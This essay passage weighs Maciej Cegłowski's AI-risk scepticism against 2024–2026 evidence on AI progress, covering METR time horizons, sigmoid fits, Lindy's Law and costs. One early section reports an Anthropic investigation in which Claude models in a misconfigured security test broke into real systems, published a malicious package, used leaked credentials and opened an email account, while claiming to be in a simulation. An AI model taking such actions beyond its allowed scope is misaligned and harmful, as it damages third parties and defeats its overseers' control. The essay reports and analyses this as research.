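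The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared Cegłowski's scepticism at first. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says that even with hindsight he knows no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. But there were signs of it by 2014. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet had won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

### "Completely inaccessible to experiment"

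In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment "given our current technology". Gray agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem". MIRI tried to reduce it by stating ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. Gray also mentioned a different research agenda by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah that concentrated on problems in present and near-future systems. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, where researchers now run experiments of the kind Cegłowski thought impossible.

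In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, which gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

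To find out whether that belief explained the model's behaviour, the researchers restarted it from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model acknowledge more often that it might do harm, but did not change its actions much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers then built a replica of the situation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%.

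These are controlled experiments on dangerous behaviour, so AI risk is no longer completely beyond experiment. But they have limits, which Anthropic acknowledges. It had not found misalignment this severe in its tests before release. The newer models did harm in the replica only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so nobody can be sure what they would do in reality. The researchers also failed to find a single root cause in the model's training, which supports Cegłowski's remark that trained networks are opaque.

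The incidents also bear on some of Cegłowski's other arguments. He had suggested that an AI on a server would be as helpless as Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Gray had answered that an internet connection is enough, since an AI could, for example, open an email account. Mythos 5 opened one on its way to publishing the package. Cegłowski had also thought that an AI might be as idle as his brilliant roommate, who lay around playing World of Warcraft, but the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

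His "argument from Slavic pessimism" has held up much better. He said people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of building a superintelligence correctly on the first attempt. A misconfigured test that let an AI attack real companies is the sort of mistake he had in mind. But this argument is a reason to worry about AI, which is odd in a talk that argues against alarm.

The investigation was itself an example of AI doing AI research. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged. One person spending five minutes on each would need nearly 400 working years.

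### What nobody has tested, and Cegłowski since 2022

Much of the 2016 talk concerns a machine that does not exist yet. Nobody knows whether minds far beyond the human level would lose motivation as a result, or whether their goals would be as complicated as ours. Nobody has seen runaway self-improvement without human help either. Existing models give some evidence on these questions, but Cegłowski could reasonably say that Bostrom's full scenario still can't be tested.

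Cegłowski does not appear to have revisited these claims in an essay or talk since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, though he may have commented on social media. His views may have changed since 2016.

Hacker News readers discussed the 2016 talk again in June 2026, in thoughtpeddler's *Superintelligence* (2026), and some of their comments had more to do with the 2014 talk. One reader wrote that AI will advance because physics allows it. Another answered that it takes billions of dollars of new infrastructure, which society could decide not to build. The first pointed out that training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had cost $43,000 and now cost $73. A third replied that this was the wrong comparison, because the newest models keep getting bigger and their cost isn't coming down. Air travel was similar. A seat at the speed of a 707 became much cheaper, while a seat on Concorde stayed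 expensive.

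## How do people who study AI trends use or answer the argument?

No AI forecaster appears to have answered Cegłowski's 2014 talk by name. Forecasters have encountered the same argument from other people, usually as the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, and sometimes with aircraft as the example.

### Trends that stop without warning

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used both of Cegłowski's main examples to question the view, common at the time, that scaling would keep improving AI models for several more orders of magnitude. They argued that aircraft speeds in the 1970s and processor clock speeds in the 2000s had suddenly stopped rising, with no sign of it beforehand in either trendline. In both cases companies had made a business decision to compete on something else. They thought AI might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none, and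 that it was fundamentally hard to predict which.

They also thought people misread the "scaling laws", which describe how well a model predicts the next word. Nobody has found a comparable law for the abilities users care about. They added that good training text was getting scarce, and that companies were making models smaller because cost was holding customers back more than any lack of capability. This last point is close to Cegłowski's third brake.

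In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Companies train these models largely by rewarding them for correct solutions to problems a computer can check, so the shortage of human text mattered less than Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. The two had written that models might learn to program from their own attempts, much as AlphaGo learned Go, but they expected such fields to be exceptions.

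### A sigmoid fitted to AI progress

If trends stop that suddenly, nobody can predict the end by fitting a curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) still used curve fitting in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that AI's inflection point had probably passed.

Their data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software tasks, mostly by timing them, and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

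Ge and his co-authors took the 15 models that METR counted as leading at their release and fitted a sigmoid to their horizons. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. The authors warn that this comparison isn't fair, because METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. In the sigmoid fit, a ten-minute error counts the same whether the true horizon is one minute or two hours, so the few most recent models largely determine the shape.

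Their second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. The first passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and they projected that the second would do so on 6 June 2026. When one component slows down, a newer one takes over, and the product can still look exponential. Jets did the same for airliner speeds when propeller planes were nearing their limits. On this account, AI will level off unless someone finds another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They offered the model to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

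There was already evidence against the simple sigmoid when the paper was published. A sigmoid reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve can't rise much above four and a half hours. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, but that model was not among the 15 in the paper. Two weeks after the paper, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the sigmoid's ceiling.

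*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR does not fit a sigmoid to its data. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR sees no reason yet to expect growth to slow. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, but they see no reason to assume that the exponential trend will continue.

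### Lindy's Law

In a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids, Scott Alexander gives the Ge paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The runners-up are forecasters who announced year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and UN demographers who kept expecting falling birth rates to steady. Alexander accepts that aircraft speeds hit a plateau and that AI will too, but he objects that the plateau in aircraft speeds gives no indication of when AI will reach its own.

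He thinks the best way to find out is to understand what produces the trend, as epidemiologists do when they work out how many people are left to infect. He proposes Lindy's Law for people who can't do that. It is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

The rule follows from assuming that you have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. A trend that has lasted *t* years will end within the next *s* years only if more than *t*/(*t* + *s*) of its life is already over. Since every fraction is equally likely, the chance of that is *s*/(*t* + *s*). Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, so the trend has lasted seven years, and the chance that it will end within another two is 2/9, or 22%.

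The same calculation can be applied to flight in 1965, with progress stopping by 1976, the year the SR-71 set a record that remains unbeaten. It can also be applied to AI from other starting dates. The dates below, except 2019, come from a list of landmarks in Alexander's follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

| Trend | Counting from | Years so far | Chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
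| Flight, 1965 | First powered flight, 1903 | 62 | 15% by 1976 |
| Flight, 1965 | First jet, 1939 | 26 | 30% by 1976 |
| AI, 2026 | Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% within two years |
| AI, 2026 | Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% within two years |
| AI, 2026 | Scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% within two years |
| AI, 2026 | Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% within two years |

The rule did not do badly on flight. Someone who applied it in 1965 would have taken a stop seriously without expecting one, and a single case can't show whether 15% or 30% was right. But the result depends heavily on the start date, which the rule doesn't help you choose. Someone who thinks reasoning models began a new trend gets a risk of a stop more than four times as high as someone who starts with deep learning.

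The rule also assumes that the trend is still going, which can be hard to know. By 1965 airliners hadn't become any faster in seven years, but there was little reason to worry, because nine years had passed between the Stratocruiser and the 707. AI companies release models every few months, so a stall should show up much sooner. People also usually ask about a trend once it has become spectacular, rather than at a random time.

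Platt did better than the rule in 1965 by thinking about what journeys people wanted to make. That supports Alexander's preference for understanding the process, though Platt reasoned the same way about computers and was wrong.

In the follow-up, Alexander considers the claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence without a new paradigm. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so Lindy's Law gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. He expects companies to adopt it quickly if scaling stalls, because they already have the computers. However, a new paradigm keeps a trend going only if somebody will pay to use it. Aviation engineers had the next paradigm in rocket planes, which were already flying far faster than jets, but airlines had no use for them.

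### A physical limit, or a budget cut

Physics explains why towers and hot-air balloons can't reach the Moon, but nobody knows of a comparable law for language models, as the security researcher Carlini (2025) points out in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. For years he thought of them as toys, but they passed every limit he had in mind. So he asks sceptics to name in advance something that language models will never do. The last candidate he could think of was producing new knowledge, but the 3-SAT algorithm that a Claude model found in October 2026 is new knowledge.

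Carlini still suspected that something would get in the way, though he had no idea what. He thought both human-level AI within three years and a five-year plateau were possible. Like Alexander, he wondered who had the burden of proof, and suggested it might now lie with people who doubt a trend that has held across six orders of magnitude. He told his readers that he was about to join Anthropic.

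Carlini's example of a plateau is NASA. In 1958 the agency received 0.1% of the American federal budget. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within another five and never recovered. Anyone extrapolating from the years of growth would have expected a base on the Moon. The rockets still worked, but the government paid for fewer of them. Carlini saw a risk of the same thing in AI, where the cost of the most expensive training run had risen from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions five years later.

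This is a better parallel for AI than a physical speed limit, and it fits what happened to the Boeing 2707. But NASA had one main customer, and Carlini notes that putting people on the Moon earned nothing. AI companies sell to millions of customers, so their budgets depend much more on whether the product is useful.

Carlini's case for continued exponential growth was that models might help build their successors. In November 2026 METR reported that AI might be roughly doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check this well because the published report is heavily redacted.

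### What happened to the measurements in 2026

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By 5 March she had published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had already covered half the distance to her prediction. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

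METR published a new suite with longer tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the old trend and roughly at the top of Cotra's range. The two-part sigmoid has not matched the measurements either. It stayed close to METR's old trend until July 2026 and then flattened, while the measured horizon kept rising.

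ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The claim that models can do a week's work is therefore much less certain than the claim that the horizon keeps doubling. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

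The new suite also includes work that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below METR's standard for designing tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 was now on the borderline.

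Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On real jobs that employees gave them, models succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam says the gap is growing. Part of the gap may come from jobs that nobody could have done. If a quarter of requests were impossible, even a perfect model would complete only 75% of them. But the gap is still too large to treat METR's chart as a measure of ordinary office work, and METR says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

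### Why one measure looks exponential and another linear

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of the 11th. The top score had been rising linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, while METR's time horizon grows about tenfold a year.

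The two measures mostly show the same progress on different scales. In METR's formula, a model's chance of completing a task depends on the logarithm of the model's horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. In Epoch's, a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch's points therefore behave like the logarithm of METR's horizon, and each doubling of the horizon adds about the same number of points, roughly four at recent rates. Stine's chart of transport speeds also used a logarithmic scale.

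So a steady climb on Epoch's index is no evidence that AI is slowing down. A plateau would look flat on both charts. It is harder to say which chart better describes "real" ability, because neither scale has units with a fixed meaning. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in the horizon was therefore easier to achieve. But leading models have been past that easier range since 2025, and the horizon's doubling has not slowed.

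A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Epoch gave six models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

### The three brakes on AI

Rising cost is the constraint that affects AI companies most. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, and that it had promised to spend about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan works only if revenue keeps growing fast. Much of the industry's money is also borrowed. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were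 on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If lenders lost confidence, spending could fall as abruptly as NASA's budget did, even if the models could still have learned more. Investors are still providing money so far. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, according to the Associated Press.

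AI's harmful side effects have led to proposals for much broader limits than the ban on supersonic flight. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason magazine. A quieter aircraft could satisfy people who objected to sonic booms, but many supporters of these proposals object to the capability itself, so their opposition is likely to grow as models improve.

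The evidence that AI is already good enough is weak. Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. These figures don't separate customers who want a better model from those buying AI for the first time, and some of the spending may have shifted from OpenAI, whose growth rate has stagnated, according to Fortune.

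The failures on real work are more informative. By 1958 a passenger could already cross the Atlantic in a few hours, and a faster aircraft could only shorten the trip. But a company that wants to hand over a whole job still can't rely on a model to do it, so it has a reason to pay for a better one. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails, though, may not have needed a better model for years.
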